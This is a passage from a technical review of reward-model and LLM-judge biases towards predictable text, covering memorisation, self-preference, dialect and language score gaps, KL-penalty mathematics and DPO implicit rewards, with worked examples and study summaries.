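But quality could also explain part of the pattern, because text that a good language model predicts more easily than weaker ones do may be better text. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B belong to the same family and presumably write in similar styles, yet every reward model's scores correlate positively with familiarity to the larger model and negatively with familiarity to the smaller one. That looks more like an effect of capability than of style. Capability can't fully explain the pattern, though, because the correlations for Gemma 3 12B, another fairly capable model, are all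 close to zero or slightly negative.

The calculation also pools responses to different prompts. Bradley-Terry training only fixes the score gaps between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model might score every response to a coding question higher than every response to a request for a poem. If coding answers are also relatively predictable to Qwen, a correlation would appear even if style never affected which response won. Fein and colleagues make a similar argument about length and recommend measuring that correlation within each prompt. Their robustness checks for style changed the type of correlation, the unit of length and the set of comparison models, but addressing this problem would require comparing the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt.

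The test also can't detect whether reward models favour typical text in general, because it subtracts what the language models have in common, so it would miss a bias towards clichés. Subtracting the median also makes a mixture of positive and negative correlations likely, since a response that is unusually predictable to some of the models must be unusually unpredictable to others. The negative correlations in the table are therefore not evidence that reward models score predictable text lower. A test for typicality bias would correlate reward with the plain per-byte likelihood instead.

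### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, offer more direct evidence that reward models learn to recognise who wrote a response. They measured how much a reward model's preference between two responses depends on whether that pair was in its training data. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. If the models give the human's choice an average probability of 0.9 when the pair was in training and 0.6 when it wasn't, the pair's memorisation score is 0.3. A pair that gets 0.95 either way scores zero, because the general rules the models have learned are enough to get it right.

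The researchers then looked for features that predict these scores in two public datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (137,000). PRISM users start each conversation by comparing responses from several of 21 language models. Which of these models wrote the responses was the strongest predictor of how the reward model behaved. Reward models learned that certain language models usually win, and on new pairs they did much worse when the usual winner had lost. They got such exceptions right mainly by memorising them.

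The reward models ranked the 21 language models broadly as users did, so guessing which response is better from which model wrote it is often sensible. It fails when a usually weak model writes the better answer. Such guessing would also produce correlations like those of Fein and colleagues even if the starting model contributed nothing. In Community, one language model wrote all the responses in each comparison, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. They memorised pairs from one wave of recruited users.

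Verhoeven and colleagues also found that reward models rely too much on simple signs of a good response. On unseen pairs, the models tended to favour longer, more complex responses and ones that comply with the request. They had to memorise cases where the user preferred a refusal or a very short reply, sometimes a single word. The preference for complex responses is, if anything, evidence against a bias towards plain, predictable prose, although complexity and predictability are different measures.

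Third, the reward models closely fitted easy training pairs, in which the user rated one response far above the other, but on unseen pairs they did little better on easy ones than on others. In PRISM this is partly by design, since the training objective used the size of the user's preference, but the same pattern appeared in Community. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that reward models should instead reserve memorisation for difficult pairs. Typicality bias would have the most effect when two responses are about equally good. If training teaches reward models little about such pairs, superficial cues can have more influence on which response scores higher.

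These results describe associations in two datasets and don't show how the reward models work internally. Individual memorisation scores are also noisy, because each pair had only five held-out runs. A smaller repeat of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Same content, different wording

Nik Khah and Bahreini note that testing whether a machine judge favours novelty requires comparing outputs of equal value. The studies of reward models that come closest to this compare scores for the same content in two dialects or several languages.

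In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used automated rules to convert 1,843 benchmark items from mainstream American English into African American Language, which is rarer in training data and so probably less predictable to most language models. All 17 reward models they tested scored the mainstream versions higher, with moderate to large effects (0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations).

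A typicality bias would produce this result, but so would reasonably penalising awkward text. Speakers of the dialect had rated one conversion tool's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no reliable difference. But these texts weren't chatbot responses, and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt.

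Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found the opposite of a typicality bias. They gave four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher (a rank correlation of −0.81), and English scored lowest. Scores were also higher in languages where the responses had a lower total log-likelihood. One reward model gave a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech −4.5 in English and +3.6 in Ukrainian.

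The comparison across languages doesn't show that reward models score surprising text higher. The translations came from an existing benchmark and covered the prompts as well as the responses, so a Ukrainian response and an English one never answer the same prompt, and preference training does almost nothing to put their scores on a common scale. Within a single language, chat responses with lower total likelihood mostly received lower scores. This fits a typicality bias, but it also fits a preference for better answers, and total likelihood depends on length.

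A proper test would have reward models score matched, full-length pairs like those needed for a direct experiment on raters. The score gap within each pair would measure a reward model's typicality bias. Running the test on reward models with the same preference data but different starting models would help to separate bias inherited from the starting model from bias learned from raters' preferences. None of the studies above does this. They make it likely that scalar reward models respond to who appears to have written a text, and fairly likely that they score common words slightly higher, but they leave open whether a reward model would give the more predictable of two equally good answers a higher score.

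## Do language models used as judges prefer text they find predictable?

Some developers replace the trained reward model with a general-purpose language model as a judge. Training a policy on a judge's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A judge can also label the comparisons that an ordinary reward model learns from. Either way, the judge's errors become part of what the policy learns to maximise.

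Language model judges' verdicts correlate with how likely they find the text, and several judges favour likely text more than people do, but the effect shrinks when researchers allow for quality. A judge could easily favour predictable text because it computes the probability of every token it reads. If those probabilities influence its verdicts, a policy could get more reward by writing what the judge itself would have written. However, the effect barely grew in the one study that followed judges through training.

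### Judges compared with people

The usual source for the claim that language models used as judges prefer predictable text is Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first posted in 2024. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported a "likelihood bias" in models that graded grammar corrections and descriptions of data. Wataoka and his co-authors wanted to explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses. They used Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two chatbots, and had eight of the chatbots in the dataset judge the same pairs in both display orders.

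GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges. When people preferred GPT-4's response, its choice matched theirs 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other response, its choice matched theirs only 42.5% of the time, a gap of 52 points. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had sizeable gaps. The other five judges had gaps close to zero, and three of those were slightly negative.

The researchers then grouped the pairs by how much the two responses differed in perplexity under the judge, and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they couldn't obtain those models' perplexities. Of the remaining six judges, four favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. StableLM showed no clear tendency, and the paper's text and figure caption give conflicting results for Dolly. For the same four judges, the win rate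 at a given perplexity gap was about the same whether or not one of the responses was the judge's own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges prefer familiar text whoever wrote it, and prefer their own text because it is familiar. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

Comparing judges with people is a sensible way to control for quality, since people should also prefer likelier text if it is better. But the analysis doesn't separate perplexity from length, so a judge that favours long answers more than people do could produce the same pattern. People's votes are also noisy, which weakens the measured link between their preferences and perplexity, so a judge with the same standards but more consistent verdicts would look biased. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12B, also doesn't fit the perplexity explanation of self-preference.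 It favoured low-perplexity text and assigned lower perplexity to its own responses than to other models', yet its self-preference was slightly negative.

Mathematics allows a stricter comparison because a solution's final answer is either right or wrong. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solve the same problems for *Rectify Evaluation Preference*. They kept sets of three solutions, one from each model, that reached the same final answer, and balanced the sets so that half the answers were wrong. Each model then judged all 1,890 solutions. Qwen2-7B accepted 72% of its own wrong solutions and rejected 6% of its own right ones. It accepted 33% of Mistral's wrong solutions and rejected 31% of Mistral's right ones. For all three judges, the lower a solution's perplexity, the more the errors shifted from rejecting right solutions towards accepting wrong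 ones.

Correctness can't explain that result, although two solutions with the same answer can still differ in how clearly they are worked out. A preference for the judge's own work doesn't explain it alone either, because Llama was about as lenient towards Qwen's solutions as towards its own, and Mistral was very slightly more lenient towards Qwen's.

Even where a judge's preferences are clearly associated with predictability, most of the variation in them remains unexplained. In Zhou, Luo and colleagues' *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a multilingual judge's preferences correlated at about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity between two answers, which accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

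### How much self-preference remains after allowing for quality?

Self-preference is relevant because models usually find their own text especially predictable. But a good model may prefer its own answers because they are good. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a "gold" judgement from the judge's own score. If a judge scores its own responses 10 points higher than the gold judgement does, its self-preference is 10 points, however good the responses are. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead used tasks with checkable answers. It found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was deserved, and that the undeserved part persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

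A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer, so it will sometimes choose its own bad one by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They measured how often a judge voted for its own response when that response was worse than a reference response, then replaced it with a similarly inferior response from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

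On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior responses an average probability of 38% and other models' inferior responses about 33%, which leaves 5 points of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 51% of the examples stayed statistically significant, and only about 10% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Some of the remaining self-preference is substantial, reaching 9 points on AlpacaEval for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12 for the 32-billion one. When judging news summaries, however, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own by about 20 points.

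This is fairly strong evidence that familiarity has only a small effect. A judge's own bad answers should usually be more predictable to it than another model's bad answers, so a strong preference for familiar text would have remained after the control. The test provides much weaker evidence about typicality, because any credit for clichés would largely cancel out in the subtraction.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured likelihood directly. Judges from four open model families made 9,312 judgements, comparing responses from every pair of families. No judge saw its own responses, but some responses came from a different-sized model in the judge's family. To avoid mistaking a family's strength for bias in its judge, the researchers compared the support each family's responses got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other three. Same-family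 judges gave 6.7 percentage points more support on average.

Same-family responses were also more predictable to the judge by 0.69 nats per token, which makes each token about twice as probable. Adding likelihood to a regression that already controlled for family strength, length and style cut the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116. Likelihood had a coefficient of 0.144 per standard deviation, so a response one standard deviation more predictable than its rival would win about 54% of the time, compared with 59% for human raters in the HelpSteer data. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when the judge's choice reversed with the display order, which happened in 55% of pairs and pulls the estimate towards 50%. They also controlled for quality mainly through each model family's average strength, so the likelihood coefficient may partly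 reflect differences in quality between individual responses.

Some self-preference can't come from predictability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges scored the same text differently depending on its stated author. When the researchers removed stylistic cues and controlled for quality and each judge's severity, self-preference was no longer significant.

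### Following two model families through training

These studies examine finished models, so they can't show whether training made the judges favour predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr (which is built on Mistral 7B), whose developers had published a checkpoint from each training stage. Both families start from a base model, which first learns to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Zephyr's training ends there, but OLMo-2 has a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

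Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the stories' surprisal was measured with the other family's base model. Stories by OLMo-2's fine-tuned checkpoints had 7.0 to 9.2% less surprisal per token than stories by its base model, and the reduction for Zephyr was 24 to 25%. Nearly all of the drop came at SFT, and DPO reversed a little of it.

The researchers also measured how familiar each story was to its own family's final model, by taking its surprisal under that model and subtracting its surprisal under the family's base model. OLMo-2's stories became more familiar at each stage of training, with the difference falling from +0.43 nats per token before SFT to −0.12 after SFT and −0.57 after DPO. So preference training moved the writing towards the family's own style without making it more predictable to an outside model.

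If training affected judging in the same way, later checkpoints should increasingly prefer predictable stories. To test this, the researchers had every checkpoint judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. Because base models can't follow instructions, they gave each judge both stories and an unfinished sentence about which was better, then measured the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged over both display orders and controlled for length.

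The second column of the table shows how many percentage points a judge's choice shifts towards a story that is 1 nat per token more predictable. A negative number means a shift away from it. The last two columns show how often the judge chose an intact story over the same words in random order when the sentence used the word "better" and when it used "more creative".

| Judge | Shift towards predictable story (points per nat) | Chose intact story, "better" | Chose intact story, "more creative" |
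|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | −2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −7.6 | 98% | 40% |

OLMo-2's judges slightly favour predictable stories, but its base model already did, and training increased this preference by at most about 1 point per nat. Zephyr's judges favour less predictable stories. The two stories in an average pair differed in predictability by only 0.3 to 0.4 nats per token, so this difference shifts even the final OLMo-2 judge's preference by less than 3 points. The corresponding shift for human raters in HelpSteer was about 7 points, though the tasks were different and that figure doesn't control for length.

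With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a modest change. The researchers calculated a one-sided 95% upper bound on how far training could have moved any judge towards predictable stories: 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the tenth of pairs that differed most in predictability. The true bound may be somewhat higher, because this method can understate uncertainty with so few prompts.

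The bound also covers only the preference that training adds. A judge could have a larger preference from pretraining, and OLMo-2's base model is the only judge in the table whose preference is statistically distinguishable from zero. The direction of the preference is also uncertain, because the two stories in each pair always came from different training stages, and later stages produce more predictable text. A judge that favoured later-stage stories for some other reason would therefore appear to favour predictability. When the researchers controlled for stage, the estimates for two of OLMo-2's three trained judges changed sign.

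### What training changed instead

The last column of the table shows a much larger effect than any preference for predictable text. Both base models could distinguish a story from scrambled words when asked which was more creative, but none of the trained judges could reliably. Most tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT judge confidently chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, perhaps because training had taught it that "creative" means unusual. Using each model's normal chat format made no difference, but asking which was "better" fixed the problem.

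The "better" wording contained a typo and read "The more better response is Response". The researchers corrected the grammar and repeated the scrambled-text test on the two SFT judges, and both passed.

Training also made some judges more sensitive to length. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's base judge favoured a story twice as long as its rival by about 5 points, and its DPO judge by about 12, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. With training, OLMo-2's judges increasingly favoured shorter stories when asked which was better, but longer ones when asked which was more creative. Display order also mattered more after training. When judges were asked which story was more creative, the average disagreement between the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr. Most of these biases would distort a reward more than the preference for predictability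 does.

In both families, the judges chose the story that fitted the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50 to 70% of the time. These are small models by current standards, and a stronger judge would presumably do better.

### Less predictable stories are often worse

A judge's preference for predictable text is hard to interpret. Nik Khah and Bahreini found this when they tried to get less predictable stories of equal quality from Zephyr's final model.

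They first asked the model for a response with a probability under 10%. The resulting stories were no less predictable than its ordinary ones, possibly because the model used stock melodrama such as apocalypses and hidden rooms. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more common, increased surprisal by 0.77 nats per token but also damaged some stories. In one, a character says that a river shown on a map hasn't existed for centuries, then asks why the map doesn't show it.

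A third method paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The two authors rated the stories in four pairs from this method and four from the temperature method, without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. The authors preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. A judge that made the same choices might just be favouring coherence, even though it would look biased towards predictable text.

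Eight pairs are too few to estimate how strongly coherence and predictability go together, and four were deliberately extreme. The authors never ran a judge on these pairs. But the same objection applies to any study that treats a preference for low-perplexity text as bias without checking the quality of the high-perplexity text. Looking for surprising sentences wouldn't replace reading the stories, since only one of the seven sentences that broke a story's logic was in the most surprising quarter of that story's sentences.

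### Human and AI fiction

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) seems to show a much stronger bias. It compares 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and a Llama 3.3 70B judge rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. People rated the two sets similarly, with average creativity ratings of 3.16 for human stories and 3.27 for AI stories. The judge scored AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. For novelty, it gave human stories 4.20 and AI stories 4.90, and it gave every AI story the maximum 5 for originality.

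The authors call this self-preference, but no Llama model wrote any of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for AI-written prose. All 11 of the judge's scores correlated negatively with perplexity under the judge, which suggests that predictability might be the reason. People's ratings also correlated weakly and negatively with perplexity on almost every quality, most strongly for effectiveness (−0.23).

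Those correlations pool human and AI stories. The two sets probably differ in grammar and polish as well as predictability, so any of these could explain why the judge scored one set higher. Among the AI stories alone, the judge gave slightly higher scores to the less predictable ones, although scores varied little because so many were perfect. This result is closer to the near-zero results for OLMo-2 and Zephyr than the headline comparison is.

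The human ratings are also an imperfect baseline, because each story had only about two. Of the 115 participants, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the researchers offered Italian versions of the human stories translated by Gemini 3 Pro. Many participants may have read the human stories in an AI's wording, which would hide some of the stylistic difference in the text given to the judge. The choice of raters matters too. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), one group of judges gave human stories an average creativity rating of 3.58 and AI stories 2.33, while two other groups rated the AI stories higher.

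Telling judges who wrote a text can reverse their preference for AI prose. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. Labelling a passage as human-written raised AI judges' preference for it by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for human judges. But during training, a policy's responses are normally compared only with other AI responses, without author labels, so comparisons within AI-written text are more relevant. In those comparisons, judges give predictable fiction little reward.

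## What does a penalty for leaving the reference model add to the reward?

Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from a reward model's score. This adds two bonuses to the reward, one for text that is likely under the reference model and one for variety. The two balance, so the penalty on its own doesn't push a policy towards more predictable text. A typicality bias in the reward model upsets that balance, though for long responses the effect is much weaker than a first calculation suggests.

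### The two parts of the penalty

Because KL divergence averages the policy's log-likelihood minus the reference model's, subtracting it from the reward reverses both signs, which gives

average score − β × KL = average score + β × (average reference log-likelihood) + β × entropy.

Entropy is the negative of the policy's average log-likelihood for its own responses. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and grows as the policy spreads its probability over more responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this decomposition as a lemma.

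Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally good, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the two bonuses, before multiplying by β, for three policies.

| Policy | Average reference log-likelihood | Entropy | Sum (minus the KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the likeliest answer | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Gives each answer a third of the time | −1.17 | 1.10 | −0.07 |
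| Copies the reference model | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |

If the penalty contained only the reference log-likelihood, the best policy would always give the reference model's most likely answer, and if it contained only the entropy, the best policy would give all three answers equally often. The sum of the two terms is highest when the policy matches the reference model.

The two bonuses also have opposite effects on length. Since longer texts have lower log-likelihoods, the reference bonus by itself would favour short responses. But longer texts can vary in more ways, so the entropy bonus by itself would favour long ones.

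### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

The comparison of Gemma with Llama relied on a formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward. That formula can be derived in a few lines. Call the distribution it describes the target, and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1:

target probability = reference probability × exp(score/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

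score = β × (target log-likelihood − reference log-likelihood) + β × ln(Z).

Putting this expression into the penalised reward makes the reference log-likelihoods cancel, which leaves

average score − β × KL(policy, reference) = β × ln(Z) − β × KL(policy, target).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the penalised reward is highest when the policy equals the target.

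Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of new evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(score/β) is the evidence and the target is the updated belief. For two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels and the rule becomes

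target odds = reference odds × exp(score gap/β).

In the three-answer example, the reference odds of the first answer against the third are 2.5 to 1. Suppose the third answer scores 0.1 higher than the first. With β at 1, the odds fall only slightly, to 2.3 to 1. With β at 0.1 they fall to 0.92 to 1, and with β at 0.05 to 0.34 to 1, which makes the third answer about three times as likely as the first. A strong penalty therefore changes the model only modestly, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also explains.

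Without a penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring response, or split its probability among responses that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. They also distinguish choosing a target policy from reaching it. The formula describes the policy that perfect training would produce, but a real run may stop early or end at a different one.

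They acknowledge that their account didn't yet explain why, in earlier experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does predict this in the simple case where rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The target's average reward is then σ²/β higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence from the reference model is σ²/(2β²), so the gain in reward is σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence.

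### Adding a typicality bias

If several answers have the same score, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that these answers therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This holds even if training shifts probability to them from worse answers. So the KL penalty by itself doesn't sharpen the distribution among answers with equal scores.

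A typicality bias does. Zhang and colleagues modelled the reward as true quality plus α times the reference log-likelihood. Multiplying a logarithm by α/β and exponentiating it raises the original probability to the power α/β. The target already contains the reference probability once, so the exponents add up:

target probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

In Bayesian terms, the prior enters the policy more than once. Any exponent above 1 on the prior widens the gaps in probability between equally good answers. An exponent of 2, for example, turns odds of 2.5 to 1 into 6.25 to 1.

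### Why the length of the response matters

The expected amount of sharpening depends on α, which the HelpSteer regression estimated at 0.57 under Llama 3.1 405B. Substituting that estimate directly into the formula with β = 0.05 gives an exponent of 1 + 0.57/0.05 = 12.4, which would be close to total collapse.

However, that estimate applies to log-likelihood per token, not to the whole text as the formula requires. For a response of T tokens, a bias of α per unit of the average is a bias of α/T per unit of the total, so the exponent becomes

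1 + α/(βT).

The table applies both versions to the three equally good answers, assuming they have the same length. The percentages come from a worked example, not measurements of a trained model, and Zhang and colleagues don't report them.

| Calculation (α = 0.57, β = 0.05) | Exponent | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
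| Length ignored | 12.4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 20-token answers | 1.57 | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| 200-token answers | 1.06 | 51% | 30% | 19% |

At 20 tokens, about the length of a one-line joke, the sharpening is noticeable, but the other answers still have some probability. At 200 tokens the sharpening almost disappears, though a smaller β would restore it. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, which at 200 tokens would give an exponent of 3.85 and raise the first answer's share to 86%.

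The bias can still affect long responses when the exponent is near 1. No 200-token response has a probability near 0.5, because the reference model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible wordings, which can differ considerably in predictability. If a response's average log-probability per token is 0.1 nats higher than that of an equally good rival, it gains 0.057 in score. With β at 0.05, this multiplies its odds against the rival by exp(1.14), or about 3.1, whatever the response length. The corrected formula therefore predicts a moderate shift towards more predictable wording without a collapse onto one response.

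Even the corrected figures are uncertain. The estimate of α is probably too high, since the regression didn't control for length or clarity. α is also measured in log-odds of a rater's choice, so rescaling the reward model's scores changes the ratio of α to β. Finally, the regression used base models, whereas the reference model in RLHF has usually had supervised fine-tuning. If raters favour text that is likely under a base model, the target multiplies the reference probability by a power of the base model's probability. This would pull the policy back towards the base model's habits, which is slightly different from sharpening the reference model's own.

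### When the reference model outweighs people's preferences

The penalty can reduce variety even without any typicality bias, by preserving an imbalance already in the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy should give each response as often as people's preferences imply, and that RLHF with a KL penalty fails to do this even with a perfect reward model.

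Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time and tea 20%, while 60% of raters prefer tea. With β at 1, the target odds for coffee are the reference model's odds (4 to 1) times the raters' odds (2 to 3), which gives 8 to 3, so the trained policy suggests coffee 73% of the time. If the reference model almost never suggested tea, the trained policy would almost never suggest it either. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse".

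To see how common the extreme case is, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt and calculated how the reference model's probability was divided between them. With both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. They suspect differences in length are the cause, but aren't certain. Even if both responses are 200 tokens long, a difference of 0.1 nats per token gives odds of almost 500 million to 1.

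This is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear, because the measurement compares two exact strings of words and a policy can recommend tea in millions of ways. Each wording may be extremely unlikely even if 40% of responses recommend tea. When all the responses have the same score, that share is still 40% after training. To show that preference collapse affects opinions, researchers would need to group responses by what they recommend and compare the totals.

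It's also debatable whether a policy should match the split in raters' opinions. Matching it seems desirable for a question of taste, but much less so when 40% of raters have chosen a factual error.

Xiao and colleagues' alternative keeps the entropy bonus but drops the reference log-likelihood for responses that are likely enough under the reference model. In their Llama-2-7B experiments with β at 0.1, the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 1.53 nats to between 1.33 and 1.40. Average response length rose from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256. Length may have risen because an entropy bonus favours longer responses when no reference term offsets it.

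### Small differences in score

The tea example used a β of 1. If β is 0.05 instead, the raters' 60% preference for tea, a score gap of 0.41, multiplies the odds for tea by about 3,300, and the policy suggests tea 99.9% of the time. The reference model's preference for coffee then has almost no effect, but the policy has still lost its variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the target often has a single peak. One is that a small gap in score becomes an exponential gap in probability. With β at 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes more than 10^43 times as likely, if both were equally probable under the reference model. The other is that when responses score equally, the target keeps any imbalance between them in the reference model. In either case, the loss of variety is built into the objective the developers set.

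*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability under the target. The probability does stay above zero, but a response that is 10^43 times less likely than its rival will never appear in practice.

Typicality bias has a fairly minor influence by comparison. With β at 0.05, a score gap of 1 (a 73% preference) multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million, while a typicality difference of 0.1 nats per token multiplies them by about 3. The target would usually be sharply peaked even without typicality bias. The bias would mainly make the peak more likely to fall on predictable text.

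GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They tried a range of β values and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

Their theory explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, the target keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run should lose one of the numbers only if the starting model hardly ever produced it. But runs that settled on 2 moved away from the target. The training process probably contributed, since chance fluctuations can build up when both answers earn the same reward and the penalty is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximising average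 reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

Another explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF normally uses the "reverse" direction, which averages over the policy's own responses, so missing some of the target's peaks may add little to the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes this view and recommends approximating the forward direction, which averages over the target's responses. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters this much only when a model is too simple to represent the target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A large language model could match both peaks. They also show that equally good answers keep their original proportions when the direction of the penalty is changed.

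### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it uses the formula for the target in reverse. It fits the Bradley-Terry model directly to preference data, with an implicit reward in place of the score (the constant for the prompt cancels when comparing two responses):

implicit reward = β × (policy log-likelihood − reference log-likelihood).

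Suppose β is 0.1. Response A has a log-likelihood of −20 under the policy and −25 under the reference model, so its implicit reward is 0.5. For response B, the log-likelihoods are −30 and −28, so its implicit reward is −0.2. The gap of 0.7 gives a predicted probability of 67% that raters prefer A.

Subtracting the reference log-likelihood means a response gets no reward simply for having been likely before training. But this doesn't remove a typicality bias in the raters' choices. If those choices follow Zhang and colleagues' equation, the best-fitting policy is the same sharpened target as before, and its implicit reward still contains α times the reference log-likelihood.

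Implicit rewards have their own weakness. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with explicit reward models, the usual kind, which have an added layer that outputs a score. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked two responses correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat.

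| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones on familiar kinds of content, including when only the wording changed, but better on mathematics and code. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of model scored about 97% on similar problems. When the problems were worded differently, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, little better than guessing.

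In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agree with a statement over ones that disagree, using four hand-written responses of each type. Both kinds learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

Guessing would have given 50%, so training had lowered the rewards of responses that meant the right thing. Razin and colleagues explain this by looking at what one training step changes. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so making "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer can make "Sure" less likely, even though both express agreement.

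An alternative explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task, writing good responses as well as recognising them. The researchers tested this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit ones, but never generated one. Removing the reference log-likelihood from the implicit reward didn't explain the gap either.

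This reliance on exact wording differs from typicality bias, because an implicit reward can be high for an unusual phrase that appeared in the winning training examples and low for a more predictable paraphrase of it.

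## How much of the loss of variety comes from preference training?

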